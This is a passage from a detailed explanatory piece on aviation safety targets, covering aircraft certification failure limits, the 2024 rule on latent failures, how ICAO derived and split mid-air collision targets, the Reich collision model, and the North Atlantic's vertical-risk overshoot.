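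The rules treat jammed flight controls similarly. According to EASA, control surfaces jam at a rate of between 10^-6 and 10^-7 per flight hour, which is 100 to 1,000 times the 10^-9 limit. Makers have generally been unable to show that jams are extremely improbable, so the rules require them to assume that a jam will happen and to design an aircraft that can still land safely. Any further failures that would then prevent a safe landing must have a combined probability of no more than 1 in 1,000. The FAA makes an exception for jams just before touchdown, when the pilots have too little time and height to recover, but the maker must still reduce the risk of such jams as far as practical.

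### Latent failures and the 2024 rule

The average risk across all flights can meet the limit even if a few flights are very dangerous. In the two-channel example, an aircraft whose hidden channel has failed without the pilots knowing is one failure away from catastrophe, and that failure has a rate of 10^-5 per hour. Until the next inspection, its passengers face ten thousand times the permitted average risk. Engineers call this specific risk because it is the risk to an aircraft in a particular state rather than the fleet average.

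The FAA cites the crash of Lauda Air Flight 004 as a catastrophe that needed only two failures, one of them latent. The crash involved the thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. Regulators afterwards required a third lock on the reverser, so that three failures would have to coincide instead of two. When the FAA changed its rules, it conceded that the previous rules had not prevented it from certifying an aircraft with this kind of weakness.

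The new rule, in force since 26 September 2024, covers every significant latent failure, meaning one that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. The maker must eliminate each one as far as practical, for example by adding a monitor that alerts the pilots. If that is impractical, the maker must minimise how long the failure could go unnoticed. One acceptable way to show this is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks at or below 1 in 1,000. The rule exempts a system that would meet its ordinary limits even if the latent failure had already happened.

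Stricter requirements apply when two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either could stay latent for more than one flight. The maker must show that

- it would be impractical to make the system tolerate a further fault,
- once a latent failure is present, the remaining failures that would complete the catastrophe have a combined probability on the order of 10^-5 per flight hour or less, and
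- the latent failures that could combine with any one active failure have probabilities that sum to no more than 1 in 1,000.

The ordinary limit of 10^-9 per hour still applies. A pair of failures that used both numerical allowances in full would have a combined rate of 10^-3 × 10^-5, or 10^-8 per hour, which is too high. To meet the limit, the design must reduce either the latent failure's probability to about 10^-4 or the active failure's rate to about 10^-6 per hour.

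A hypothetical fault tree in an appendix to the FAA circular shows how a design can meet the ordinary limit but fail the new ones. Seven combinations of failures could cause the same catastrophic condition on an aircraft with 2.5-hour flights. Their combined probability is about 9 × 10^-10 per flight hour, which is within the ordinary limit, but three of them break the rule on pairs. In the first, a latent failure with a rate of 4 × 10^-6 per hour goes unchecked for 1,000 hours, so the probability that it is present reaches 4 in 1,000. The other two pair a different latent failure with one of two active failures, whose rates add up to 3 × 10^-5 per hour, three times the stated limit.

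Manufacturers persuaded the FAA to relax its first draft of the rule. That draft would have applied the limit of 1 in 1,000 to every significant latent failure that a maker could not eliminate, unless the maker showed that the limit was impractical. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would cover a latent failure even if three or four other failures had to occur with it. The FAA kept the limit as a requirement only for pairs of failures and moved it into guidance for the general case. The agency expects the final rule to cost makers little, because they already had to meet nearly identical European requirements, which date from January 2020.

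If a latent failure remains possible, the calculated probability is valid only if airlines check for it on time. The maker must turn the necessary checks into certification maintenance requirements, which are mandatory tasks with fixed intervals. The FAA illustrates their importance with Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in 2000, killing all 88 people on board. A screw mechanism that moved the horizontal stabiliser had worn out because it was not lubricated enough. The FAA prefers automatic monitoring to periodic checks where practical, partly because mechanics can make new mistakes during complicated work on the flight line.

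### Looking for shared causes

Every multiplication in a fault tree assumes that the failures are independent, so the FAA recommends three studies to test that assumption. In one of them, the zonal safety analysis, engineers examine each area of the aircraft to see whether a fault in one piece of equipment could damage its neighbours. They might find that the cables of both channels run through the same bay, beneath a pipe that could leak.

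Particular risk analysis covers events outside the systems, such as a fire, a burst tyre, a bird strike or lightning. Engineers generally assume that the event happens, without giving it a probability, and trace what it would damage and whether the damage would spread. In common mode analysis, they look for mistakes or weaknesses that the channels share, for instance because they have the same specification, production line or maintenance mechanic.

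None of these studies has to produce a percentage like the 1% in the example. Engineers use them to find shared causes so that the designer can remove them, by routing cables separately or isolating one channel from the other. This suits the rule against single failures, which applies even to rare ones. But the fault tree then contains no term for the shared causes the engineers missed, and a very small fraction of these would be enough to exceed the limit.

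### Software and crew error

This problem is especially severe for software. Code does not wear out, so it has no failure rate like the one engineers measure for pumps. It fails when circumstances expose a mistake in it, so if both channels run the same program, both can fail at the same moment. Engineers can test a simple system exhaustively, but a complex one has too many possible states.

Aviation authorities therefore rely on development assurance, which controls how a company specifies, builds and checks a system. The company must show that its requirements are complete and correct and that the design meets them. It must also show, with "an adequate level of confidence", that it has found and corrected errors. The functional hazard assessment determines how rigorous this work must be, so software whose failure would be catastrophic receives the most scrutiny. The FAA recognises industry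 standards that set out the details, including DO-178 for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware.

This work does not yield a probability that an analyst could enter in the fault tree. The FAA's definition of a failure condition includes conditions that errors cause or contribute to, so the 10^-9 limit formally covers software mistakes. Its definition of a failure, however, excludes errors. A calculated result of 5 × 10^-10 for the two channels describes how often their hardware fails, on the assumption that development assurance has dealt with errors. Doubts about whether anyone can demonstrate such small probabilities are especially strong for software.

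The calculation leaves out errors by pilots and mechanics for a similar reason, which is that the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to calculate their probability. If a design relies on the pilots to respond to a failure, the maker has to verify that the aircraft will alert them, that they will recognise the alert, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. The maker consults pilots and human factors specialists, and may need simulator or flight tests in complex situations. If the pilots can recognise the problem and the response does not overload them, the analyst may assume that they will respond successfully.

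That simplification can hide a large risk. Suppose a failure occurs 10^-5 times per hour and is harmless if the pilots respond correctly but catastrophic if they do not. If they responded wrongly once in a thousand times, there would be 10^-8 accidents per hour, ten times the limit for a catastrophic condition, but an analysis that assumed a correct response would show no accidents. The FAA warns makers not to use crew action as a substitute for appropriate design, and asks them to consider what would happen if the pilots acted late or not at all. If the specialists conclude that pilots could not reliably do what the design requires, the maker has to change the task or the system.

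## How the mid-air collision target was derived and split by direction

Airspace planners needed a collision target to decide how far apart aircraft must fly. In 1964, parallel tracks across the North Atlantic were 120 nautical miles (222 km) apart, and planners considered cutting this to 90. Closer tracks would let more aircraft fly near the quickest route, but a smaller navigation error could then cause a collision. The FAA's *Considerations on Collision Risk Analysis for Decision Making in the NAT Region* (1981) points out that allowing only one aircraft on the tracks at a time would have eliminated the risk, but at exorbitant cost. Every practical spacing carried some risk, so planners had to decide how much was tolerable before they could judge whether 90 nautical miles was safe.

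Authorities had chosen the spacing for aircraft under radar control without any such number. According to FAA/EUROCONTROL's *A Concept Paper for Separation Safety Modeling* (1998), air forces in the 1940s kept aircraft three miles apart mainly so that their blips would not merge on the screen. The civil spacing was a compromise between controllers, who wanted less, and pilots, who wanted more. A controller with radar can see an aircraft stray and correct its course. Over the ocean, controllers relied on pilots to report their positions, so the spacing had to provide most of the protection.

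### One in ten million

*An A.T.C. Survey of North Atlantic Navigation Problems* (1965), a British paper for an IATA technical conference, gave an early figure for acceptable collision risk. It drew on the work of Reich, of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre. Reich had written three reports in 1964 on how to estimate collision risk from the errors aircraft make in flight. The survey related the acceptable risk to airworthiness criteria and adopted an accident rate of one in ten million. By that standard, planners could not safely reduce any spacing yet. Better navigation could make a spacing of 90 miles acceptable, and more data might show that aircraft could fly 1,000 or even 500 feet apart vertically.

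FAA/EUROCONTROL trace the earlier use of one in ten million in British airworthiness to the late 1950s, when the ARB had to decide whether to approve automatic landing. The ARB studied nearly twenty airline landing accidents, mostly of propeller aircraft, and found that about one landing in a million had ended in an accident. It required automatic landing systems to fail no more than once in ten million landings, a tenth of that rate, and assumed that every failure would be fatal.

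The survey's number may have come from this work. If so, it changed from a limit on one system's failures per landing to a limit on collisions between aircraft. The ARB also thought that such an analysis could show which of several designs was safer, but not much about how safe any of them was in absolute terms. Using a collision target requires an absolute estimate, because planners compare the estimated risk directly with the target.

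ICAO formed a planning group for the North Atlantic in 1965, and the group used accident records to set its collision target. The report of its fourth meeting (ICAO, 1968) included criteria for assessing a "target level of safety". According to the FAA, the group first suggested a range of values, then chose a single goal of 2 × 10^-8 accidents per flight hour for the risk from lateral spacing because it expected technology to improve. On the North Atlantic tracks, this meant about one collision in 150 years.

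Using its model, the group estimated that the existing 120-mile spacing was safe enough and that 90 miles was not, given the navigation equipment of the time. Airlines later installed more accurate systems, and in October 1980 the spacing went straight from 120 miles to 60.

### From accident records to a target

British researchers developed this approach into a general method. Brooker and Ingham described it for the UK Civil Aviation Authority in *Target Levels of Safety for Controlled Airspace* (1977), and Davies and Sharpe examined it again in a 1993 review of the North Atlantic target. The analyst starts with the historical rate of fatal accidents, R, and projects its downward trend to the years when the new spacing will be in use. The improvement factor, f, is the number of times lower the future rate should be. The analyst then assigns a fraction, c, of the result to collisions:

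target = (R ÷ f) × c.

ICAO's figures show how much this depends on judgement. In 1975, ICAO's Review of the General Concept of Separation Panel, a group of specialists in spacing standards, studied accident data for 1965 to 1973. According to FAA/EUROCONTROL, the panel found 10.5 fatal accidents per ten million flying hours, or 1.05 × 10^-6 per hour. This is close to the 10^-6 from which the JAA derived the certification limit, and well below Vincent's four per million for the 1970s.

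ICAO also published a comparison with deaths in factories, on railways and on roads, and concluded that a suitable target for all causes of accident might lie between one and six fatal accidents per ten million hours. Reaching that range from a rate of 10.5 requires an improvement by a factor of 1.75 to 10.5, so the comparison barely narrowed down how large the improvement should be.

One of the supporting comparisons also looks weak. The 1975 study put the risk of death in Britain's healthiest age groups at six per ten million hours, the same as the upper end of the range. That rate is about one death a year for every 190 people, which is surprisingly high for the healthiest ages.

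The improvement factor f combines the fall in accident rates expected anyway with any further fall the target requires. A target with f = 5 requires a fivefold improvement if rates would otherwise have stayed level, but no extra improvement if they would have fallen fivefold anyway. An analyst can reduce this ambiguity by tying the factor to a stated aim. EUROCONTROL's later method uses a factor of about 1.8, chosen to offset the expected growth in traffic.

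In 1995 ICAO's panel settled on 1.5 × 10^-8 fatal accidents per flight hour for all en-route collisions, meaning those between aircraft flying the main part of their route, away from airports. More than one pair of assumptions leads to this figure from the 1965–1973 accident rate:

| Improvement factor | Resulting rate for all causes | Fraction for collisions | Collision target |
|---|---|---|---|
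| 1.75 | 6 × 10^-7 | 2.5% | 1.5 × 10^-8 |
| 10.5 | 10^-7 | 15% | 1.5 × 10^-8 |

These rows are illustrations, not the panel's own steps. They show that a generous fraction for collisions can cancel out a demanding improvement factor, so readers can't tell from the target alone how strict the panel meant to be.

Accident records can at least suggest a value for the fraction. In EUROCONTROL's data for large Western-built jets, 3 of the 129 fatal accidents between 1990 and 2002 were mid-air collisions, or 2.3%, which is close to the value in the first row. The mid-air collision rate in the same data was 7.9 × 10^-9 per flight hour, about half the panel's figure. But with only three events, one more or one fewer would have changed that rate by a third.

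### Two accidents for each collision

Counting one collision as two accidents, as ICAO does, correctly gives the risk to each aircraft. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly for an hour and two of them collide. There has been one collision in 1,000 flight hours, but two aircraft are lost, so a passenger on any one of the 1,000 had a 2 in 1,000 chance of being in the collision. Counting two accidents therefore lets planners compare collision risk with the risk of accidents that involve one aircraft, such as a crash into a mountain, and put both into the same budget.

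Each collision counts as two accidents, so the permitted rate of collisions is half the permitted rate of accidents. A target of 1.5 × 10^-8 fatal accidents per flight hour allows 7.5 × 10^-9 collisions per flight hour. Misreading the target as a collision rate would allow twice as many collisions as intended.

The factor of two is exact only if the accident count and the flight hours cover both aircraft. EUROCONTROL's flight hours cover only large Western-built jets, so it counts a collision between two of these jets as two fatal accidents, but a collision between one of these jets and a light aircraft as one fatal accident.

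### Three equal directions

Planners set separate spacings for aircraft on neighbouring tracks (lateral), aircraft following one another along a track (longitudinal), and aircraft at different heights (vertical). Two aircraft that collide are in the same place in all three directions, so the collision is counted under the direction in which they were supposed to be separated. A collision between aircraft assigned to the same height on tracks 60 miles apart counts against the lateral share, while one between aircraft assigned to the same track at heights 1,000 feet apart counts against the vertical share.

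The panel divided its total equally, which gave each direction 5 × 10^-9 fatal accidents per flight hour, or 2.5 × 10^-9 collisions. Planners can then study a change to the spacing in one direction without recalculating the risk in the other two. ICAO's *Safety Performance Measures & Targets* (2026) still uses 5 × 10^-9 for vertical risk over the North Atlantic. The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM Risk Assessment in the Brisbane, Honiara, Melbourne, Nauru, and Port Moresby* (2024) uses the same value.

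The target has three shares because space has three directions, but their equal size is a convention. Vertical errors come from altimeters and from aircraft flying at the wrong height, lateral errors from navigation, and longitudinal errors largely from differences in speed and timing. These causes give no reason to think the errors are equally common or equally expensive to reduce. Lundberg would have given the largest share to the direction in which risk was hardest to reduce, but that would have meant comparing the costs for each direction, and the hardest direction could differ between an ocean and a busy continent.

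### The share for height-keeping equipment

The vertical share contains a further limit that is older than the share itself. Pressure altimeters become less accurate with height, so in 1960 authorities set a vertical spacing of 2,000 feet above about 29,000 feet, twice the spacing used below. ICAO concedes that the choice of 29,000 feet was based more on how high aircraft of the time could fly than on measurements. After fuel prices rose in the 1970s, the panel urged States to find out whether 1,000 feet would be enough at greater heights too. Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and four European countries began studies in 1982.

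The candidate targets ranged from 10^-9 to 10^-8 fatal accidents per flight hour. In 1988 the panel adopted 2.5 × 10^-9 and concluded that a vertical separation of 1,000 feet was technically feasible. It also used the target to work out how accurately aircraft had to hold their height.

This target covered only technical risk, which comes from errors in the equipment that measures and holds an aircraft's height. It left out turbulence, emergency descents, pilots who climbed to the wrong height, and mistaken instructions from controllers. ICAO at first told regional authorities to keep these other risks from increasing, but gave no number for them.

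In March 1997, the North Atlantic became the first region to adopt the 1,000-foot spacing. Its planners wanted a more formal limit. They had studied operational errors in their airspace and decided that these deserved at least as much attention as equipment, so they kept the technical target and added an overall target of 5 × 10^-9 for vertical collisions from any cause.

The two vertical targets overlap, so nobody should add them together:

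| What the target covers | Fatal accidents per flight hour | Collisions per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| All en-route collisions | 1.5 × 10^-8 | 7.5 × 10^-9 |
| Each direction, all causes | 5 × 10^-9 | 2.5 × 10^-9 |
| Vertical direction, equipment only | 2.5 × 10^-9 | 1.25 × 10^-9 |

The number 2.5 × 10^-9 appears twice in the table, once as a rate of collisions for a whole direction and once as a rate of accidents for equipment. Operational errors have no separate limit, so if equipment contributes 0.5 × 10^-9, they can contribute up to 4.5 × 10^-9. Equipment is limited to 2.5 × 10^-9 even if operational errors contribute nothing.

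ICAO's manual derives the overall vertical target by adding risk from other causes to the technical target, while the panel's calculation divides 1.5 × 10^-8 by three. Both give 5 × 10^-9, but their agreement is weak evidence that this is the right number, because bodies of the same organisation produced both within about two years.

### A period without collisions

Davies and Sharpe pointed out a problem with the historical method when no collisions occurred during the period studied. The fraction c is then zero, so the target is zero whatever the overall accident rate or the improvement factor. The only way to meet that target would be to let one aircraft fly at a time, which would make the airspace unusable. The method would also set a lenient target after a period with many collisions.

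Such periods are common even when the risk is not especially low. ICAO puts North Atlantic traffic in 2024 at 2.25 million flight hours, a record. At the panel's total of 7.5 × 10^-9 collisions per flight hour, this traffic would produce one collision about every 59 years, with a 43% chance of none in half a century. An analyst who looked only at the North Atlantic would probably have no collisions to study, even if the risk were several times higher than the target.

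Analysts can avoid this problem by using worldwide records, as the States did in their studies of vertical spacing. These records contain more accidents, but they also cover airspace with different traffic, equipment and control, so the worldwide rate may not apply to the ocean. Even worldwide records may contain no accidents of a given kind. EUROCONTROL, for example, found no fatal taxiway collisions of large Western-built jets in thirteen years. For kinds of accident that have not happened, its method estimates a rate from other evidence, such as incidents that could have led to an accident. The resulting rate is above zero, but it depends on a model of how often incidents turn into accidents.

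In the 1980s, some of the States instead considered all en-route collisions, worked out the average time between collisions that a given target would imply, and adjusted the target until that time seemed acceptable. This method still works when there have been no collisions, but its target can no longer be said to come from experience, and the result depends on how much traffic the planner counts. A rate per flight hour that means one collision in 59 years over the North Atlantic, which may sound tolerable, means one about every four and a half years in a fleet that flies 29 million hours a year.

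The certification limit avoids the problem because its derivation doesn't use a record for each hazard, so a condition that had never occurred received the same 10^-9 limit as any other. Planners could likewise set the fraction c for collisions by policy, but they would have to defend that choice.

### How the target differs from the certification limit

The share for one direction, 5 × 10^-9, is five times the limit for one catastrophic failure condition. But the total for en-route collisions is made up of only three such shares, while the total for aircraft systems covers an assumed hundred failure conditions. The collision total is therefore about one-seventh of the 10^-7 for systems. The two budgets also count different things, since manufacturers predict how often a condition that could destroy an aircraft will arise, while planners estimate fatal accidents, counting each collision as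 two.

Both budgets divide their totals equally for convenience, but the collision-risk planners built improvement into their method from the start, and the lateral target fell from 2 × 10^-8 to 5 × 10^-9. The JAA asked only that new designs be no worse than existing ones, and regulators have kept the values from Concorde's time.

The technical target for height-keeping is the most similar to the certification limit, because it covers equipment and leaves out human error. The overall targets also include mistakes by pilots and controllers, to which the certification calculation assigns no probabilities. An aircraft maker can therefore show that its altimeters are accurate enough for 1,000-foot spacing, but it cannot show from its own design that an airspace meets the overall vertical target.

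## How an airspace is checked against its collision target

An airspace can go for decades without a collision, so monitoring agencies cannot tell from its accident record whether it meets the vertical share of 5 × 10^-9 fatal accidents per flight hour. Instead, they count errors that could lead to a collision, such as aircraft flying at the wrong height, and use a model to calculate how many collisions to expect from them. They then compare the result, called the collision risk estimate, with the target level of safety (TLS).

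### The Reich model

Agencies still use versions of the model that Reich set out in *Analysis of Long-Range Air Traffic Systems* (1966). At the time, airlines and pilots were openly disputing navigation standards for jets on the North Atlantic. According to *An Aircraft Collision Model*, a systems analysis led to a redesigned system that settled the dispute and gave each side at least what it had originally asked for.

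The model treats each aircraft as a box. Two aircraft collide if their boxes overlap along the track, sideways and in height at the same moment. For aircraft that should be at different heights, the analyst estimates how often they pass above or below one another, how likely they are to overlap sideways, and how likely they are to be at the same height by mistake. Multiplying these estimates gives the fraction of time an aircraft spends overlapping another.

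The analyst then has to turn a fraction of time into a number of collisions, which is why relative speeds matter. The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM vertical safety assessment* (2026), a tutorial for other agencies, gives the example of an aircraft that passes others six times an hour and takes a minute each time. It is alongside another aircraft for a tenth of the time. The model works in the other direction, dividing the fraction of time by the length of one overlap to get the number of overlaps. For traffic flying in the same direction, the formula is

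N = E × (L ÷ D) × Py × Pz × (u ÷ 2L + v ÷ 2W + w ÷ 2H).

The values below are illustrative, except that the occupancy and sampling distance come from the Australian tutorial.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Fatal accidents per flight hour | To be calculated |
| E | Occupancy, the average number of aircraft on the neighbouring level within distance D, ahead or behind | 2 |
| D | Sampling distance | 120 nautical miles |
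| L, W, H | Length, wingspan and height of an aircraft | 0.04, 0.04 and 0.01 nautical miles |
| Py | Chance that two aircraft on the same track overlap sideways | 0.1 |
| Pz | Chance that two aircraft assigned to neighbouring levels are at the same height | 2 × 10^-8 |
| u, v, w | Relative speeds along the track, sideways and vertically | 20, 4 and 1 knots |

An occupancy of 2 describes traffic in which aircraft follow one another at intervals of 120 miles, so each has one aircraft from the neighbouring stream within 120 miles ahead and one within 120 miles behind. E × L ÷ D is the chance that an aircraft is directly above or below another at a given moment, here 1 in 1,500. Multiplying by Py and Pz gives a 1.3 × 10^-12 chance of overlapping in all three directions. The terms in brackets are 250, 50 and 50, so an overlap lasts 1/350 of an hour on average, or about ten seconds. The result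 is

N = 1.3 × 10^-12 × 350 ≈ 5 × 10^-10 fatal accidents per flight hour.

This is a fifth of the 2.5 × 10^-9 allowed for height-keeping equipment. N already counts each collision as two accidents.

If the neighbouring traffic flew in the opposite direction at the same occupancy, the relative speed would be about 960 knots instead of 20. Each overlap would be much shorter, but an aircraft would pass far more others per hour, and N would rise to 1.6 × 10^-8. Agencies therefore calculate the risk separately for same-direction, opposite-direction and crossing traffic and add the results. Some agencies use the number of passings per hour instead of occupancy. ICAO's *2018 Collision Risk Assessment and Large Height Deviation (Atlantico)* uses this passing frequency to measure an aircraft's exposure to vertical collision risk.

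### Measuring height errors

Pz is the most difficult input, because two different kinds of error can put aircraft at the same height. Technical risk comes from errors in height-keeping equipment such as altimeters. Pilots and controllers rely on the same altimeter reading and can't see when it is wrong, so agencies measure aircraft heights independently. Monitoring organisations for the Pacific and North America found 278 aircraft with large altimeter errors between 2016 and 2026, according to ICAO's *Report of the Thirty-First Meeting of the Regional Airspace Safety Monitoring Advisory* (2026).

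Operational risk comes from large height deviations, in which an aircraft is 300 feet or more from its expected level. Often the aircraft is at the level its pilots were told to fly, but one control centre has given the next centre the wrong level. The second centre may then clear another aircraft to the level the first aircraft is flying at.

Controllers and airlines report these deviations, and a scrutiny group decides from each report how many minutes the aircraft spent at an unprotected level and how many levels it crossed. In a training exercise from the Australian agency, a centre expects an aircraft at 31,000 feet, but at 03:40 it reaches the boundary at 33,000 feet. An alert sounds, and the controller phones the previous centre at 03:41. The group would have to judge how much of that minute counted. Analysts multiply the minutes by the modelled risk per minute and the levels crossed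 by the modelled risk per crossing, then add the technical risk.

A few long deviations can account for most of the total risk. Suppose one aircraft in the worked example spends an hour at the neighbouring level, which raises Pz, its probability of vertical overlap with the traffic there, from 2 × 10^-8 to 0.5. The chance of a collision in that hour is about 1.2%. Spread over 2.25 million flight hours, this one mistake adds 10^-8 fatal accidents per flight hour, twice the vertical share for a whole year. As with a latent failure in an aircraft system, the risk grows with the time until somebody notices.

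Even many short deviations add little to the estimated risk. In 2025, controllers reported 86 large height deviations where traffic passes between the Incheon and Shanghai centres. The receiving centre caught each one before the aircraft entered its airspace, so each counted as zero minutes and the estimated operational risk was zero.

### The North Atlantic overshoot

ICAO's *NAT Annual Safety Report* (2024) covers the world's busiest oceanic airspace, where jets cross between Europe and North America at 29,000 to 41,000 feet. They flew 2.25 million hours there in 2024 without an accident. The estimated vertical collision risk was 33.1 × 10^-9 fatal accidents per flight hour, 6.6 times the target. Each collision counts as two accidents, so at 2024 traffic levels this rate would mean an average of about one collision every 27 years, compared with one every 178 years at the target.

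About 90% of the estimated risk came from time aircraft spent at the wrong level. ICAO's rate implies about 258 such minutes in the year. On these figures, a single aircraft could use up the region's vertical share for the year by flying at the wrong level for roughly 45 minutes.

Four deviations, lasting 71, 28, 24 and 22 minutes, had an especially large effect on the estimate. The figure of 33.1 × 10^-9 leaves out one of them, in the Bodø area off Norway, where the analysts had no traffic data. Including it raises the estimate to 39.0 × 10^-9, and removing all four lowers it to 17.3 × 10^-9, still more than three times the target. The 71-minute deviation contributed 15% of the 39.0 × 10^-9 estimate, while the other three, which lasted 74 minutes in total, contributed 40%. Those three happened further north, and the model uses different traffic and navigation data for each zone.

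The estimate was 20.3 × 10^-9 in 2023, and long deviations do not fully explain the increase since then. The fraction of flying time spent at unprotected levels was slightly lower in 2024. ICAO attributes part of the rise to updated data on how closely aircraft follow the centre of their track, which changed Py. Modern navigation is so accurate that two aircraft on the same track are often exactly in line, so nothing else separates them if one is at the wrong height.

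Pilots can reduce this danger by flying slightly to one side of the route's centreline. Under the strategic lateral offset procedure, they choose at random between the centreline and lines one or two nautical miles to its right. In November 2024 an aircraft climbed without permission and levelled off at the same height beside another aircraft, whose crew happened to be flying two nautical miles right of the centreline.

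If every crew chose its line at random, two aircraft on the same track would share a line a third of the time. But in 2025 one airline flew 99.9% of its flights on the one-mile line, so two of its aircraft on the same track would almost always share a line.

Counting the offset also lowers the estimate considerably. ICAO's *2018 Annual Safety Report* (2019) gives a vertical estimate of 76.4 × 10^-9 fatal accidents per flight hour without offsets and 16.9 × 10^-9 with them. Both exceed the target of 5 × 10^-9 for each direction, so the overshoot is not new. The estimates below are in units of 10^-9 fatal accidents per flight hour.

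| Year | Flight hours, millions | Vertical estimate | Lateral estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.09 | 16.9, with offsets | 13.8 |
| 2021 | 1.15 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 2022 | 1.90 | 8.8 | 12.9 |
| 2023 | 2.11 | 20.3 | 12.7 |
| 2024 | 2.25 | 33.1 | 8.1 |
| 2025 | 2.39 | 22.0 | 4.9 |

The figures for 2025 come from ICAO's *NAT Annual Safety Report* (2025). The vertical estimate fell by a third even though traffic reached a record high, and the lateral estimate met its target for the first time since 2021. Two long deviations made up 44% of the vertical risk, but without them the estimate would still have been 12.4 × 10^-9.

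There were no accidents in 2025 either, but this is only weak evidence that the estimates are too high. Even if the vertical estimates for 2022 to 2025 were all correct, there was about a 91% chance of no vertical collision in those four years.

### Other regions

Most Asian and Pacific airspaces met the vertical target in 2025. The table gives estimates in the same units, along with the number of large height deviations reported per 100,000 flight hours.

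| Airspace | Vertical estimate, 2025 | Reports per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic | 22.0 | 6.2 |
| Pacific, excluding Japan's airspace | 8.05 | 3.8 |
| Japan | 3.21 | 3.1 |
| Australia and neighbouring islands | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| Southeast Asia | 1.82 | 1.1 |
| South Asia and Indian Ocean | 1.14 | 3.2 |
| China | 0.92 | 10.7 |

According to ICAO's *2025 Asia Pacific Consolidated Safety Report* (2026), the estimated collision risk was 5.67 × 10^-9 in the Pacific area, which here includes Japan, just over the target. In the Asia area it was 1.55 × 10^-9. Time spent at the wrong level explains part of the difference. Deviations added up to 383 minutes in the Pacific area and 384 in the Asia area, but aircraft in the Asia area flew almost three times as many hours.

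Some of the low estimates may reflect missing reports. Over three years, several centres, including Delhi and Hanoi, sent monthly returns with no deviations to the agency that monitors much of southern Asia, and ICAO's regional meeting said deviations might be under-reported. Myanmar sent no reports for 2025. In the Australian agency's airspace, reports rose from 71 in 2024 to 123 in 2025, and the estimate rose from 0.92 × 10^-9 to 2.2 × 10^-9. An airspace where errors are reported conscientiously can therefore look more dangerous than one where they aren't.

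### The response of April 2026

The chair of the North Atlantic's safety oversight group presented a response to the 2024 results at an ICAO workshop in Paris on 27 April 2026. The chair described the airspace as "operationally sound today" and listed the vertical estimate first among the issues to address. The main measures were better surveillance and reviews of the risk model and of whether the TLS is realistic for current operations.

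Better surveillance addresses the cause most directly. Radar on land doesn't reach across the ocean, but satellites can pick up the position and height that aircraft broadcast automatically. The presentation cited undetected deviations lasting 170 and 77 minutes, both longer than any in 2024, and proposed using satellites more to find such errors sooner.

Results from the airspace between the Mumbai and Muscat control centres suggest that satellite surveillance can reduce risk. Reported deviations there fell from 138 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, while their contribution to operational risk fell from 2.79 × 10^-9 to 0.04 × 10^-9. ICAO credits satellite surveillance in Indian airspace with improving coverage. Risk fell much more than the number of reports, which would be expected if controllers were catching errors earlier. However, satellite surveillance has not been enough to bring the North Atlantic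 within its target, even though about 70% of traffic there could already use it by 2024.

ICAO has also been removing the separate clearance that crews used to receive before an ocean crossing, which the presentation lists as a response to confusion between flight plans and clearances. But ICAO blames this change for most of the 38% rise in reported events in 2025. Some crews had followed their planned route or height when controllers had cleared them for another. Reports from Gander, the Canadian centre where most of the increase occurred, returned to normal in the second half of the year.

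The model review is harder to judge. ICAO plans to use a revised model from the 2026 results onwards, with better occupancy data and less influence from unusually long deviations. This is statistically reasonable, because the current model scores a long deviation using average traffic even if no other aircraft were nearby, so two or three events can swing the estimate from year to year. But long undetected deviations are also the most plausible way for a collision to happen. The new model will be more accurate if it reduces their influence by using the traffic that was actually nearby, but simply giving outliers less weight would hide the main source of risk.

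If agencies now detect many errors they used to miss, the same 5 × 10^-9 target is stricter in practice than when ICAO adopted it, which could justify reviewing it. But the target is meant to express how much risk is tolerable, and that doesn't depend on how well agencies count errors. If old estimates missed many deviations, the airspace was more dangerous than people thought.

### A soft limit or an alarm

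Aircraft have kept flying over the North Atlantic although the estimated vertical collision risk has exceeded its target every year since 2022. The April 2026 response neither widens the spacing between aircraft nor restricts traffic. The annual report for 2025 maintains that safety "meets or exceeds global expectations" even when a year's estimate exceeds the target, and calls the target a reference point to read alongside the wider operational context. Authorities therefore appear to treat 5 × 10^-9 as a soft limit that estimates can exceed for years.

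The overshoot is also too large to offset with unused shares from the other two directions. The vertical estimate for 2025 was 22.0 × 10^-9, which is higher than the panel's total of 15 × 10^-9 for all three directions. An aircraft maker whose calculation exceeded the limit for a catastrophic condition by a similar factor would normally have to change the design before the regulator certified it. But airspace planners are checking a system already in use, and closing it would cause large problems of its own.

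The other reading is that the target works as an alarm, which helps authorities locate a problem but doesn't specify the remedy. In the Pacific, a 64-minute deviation led to a software change in the air traffic control system and refresher training for controllers. On the routes between California and Hawaii, controllers introduced several measures against coordination errors, including a tool that warns of conflicts caused by incorrect transfer information. The number of deviations hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, but their total duration halved and the estimate fell from 15.1 × 10^-9 to 6.4 × 10^-9.

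There is a good reason not to restore the old 2,000-foot spacing automatically when an airspace misses its vertical target. Wider spacing would do little about the errors behind most of the risk, which put one aircraft at another's level. Those aircraft are in danger whether the next level is 1,000 or 2,000 feet away. Wider spacing would also leave fewer levels, so each would be more crowded.

A collision target is useful as an alarm only if exceeding it obliges somebody to act until the risk is reduced. Neither North Atlantic report sets a date for getting back within the vertical target, or a level of risk at which traffic would have to be cut. The 2026 estimate will be especially hard to interpret because the model and the surveillance will change at the same time. ICAO could help by publishing results from both the old and new models, just as it published 2018 results with and without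 offsets. If only the new model's estimate falls, and aircraft spend as many minutes at the wrong level as before, the improvement will have come from the change of model.

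## How the airspace target is divided among causes and organisations

Planners can use the share for each direction to judge a spacing, but engineers can't use it to work out how accurate a radar has to be. If the radar shows an aircraft in the wrong place, two aircraft may be closer together than the controller thinks. An authority that sets the minimum distance on the screen therefore has to divide the target again, this time by cause, to get a limit for collisions caused by radar error alone.

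### The share for radar error

Brooker, who had helped to set out the British method for collision targets in the 1970s, followed the division down to radar in 2004.

| Step | Fatal accidents per flight hour |
|---|---|
| All en-route collisions | 1.5 × 10^-8 |
| The two horizontal directions together | 1.0 × 10^-8 |
| Radar error, at 10% of the horizontal target | 10^-9 |

The two horizontal directions stay together because a radar can misplace an aircraft along its track or to one side of it.

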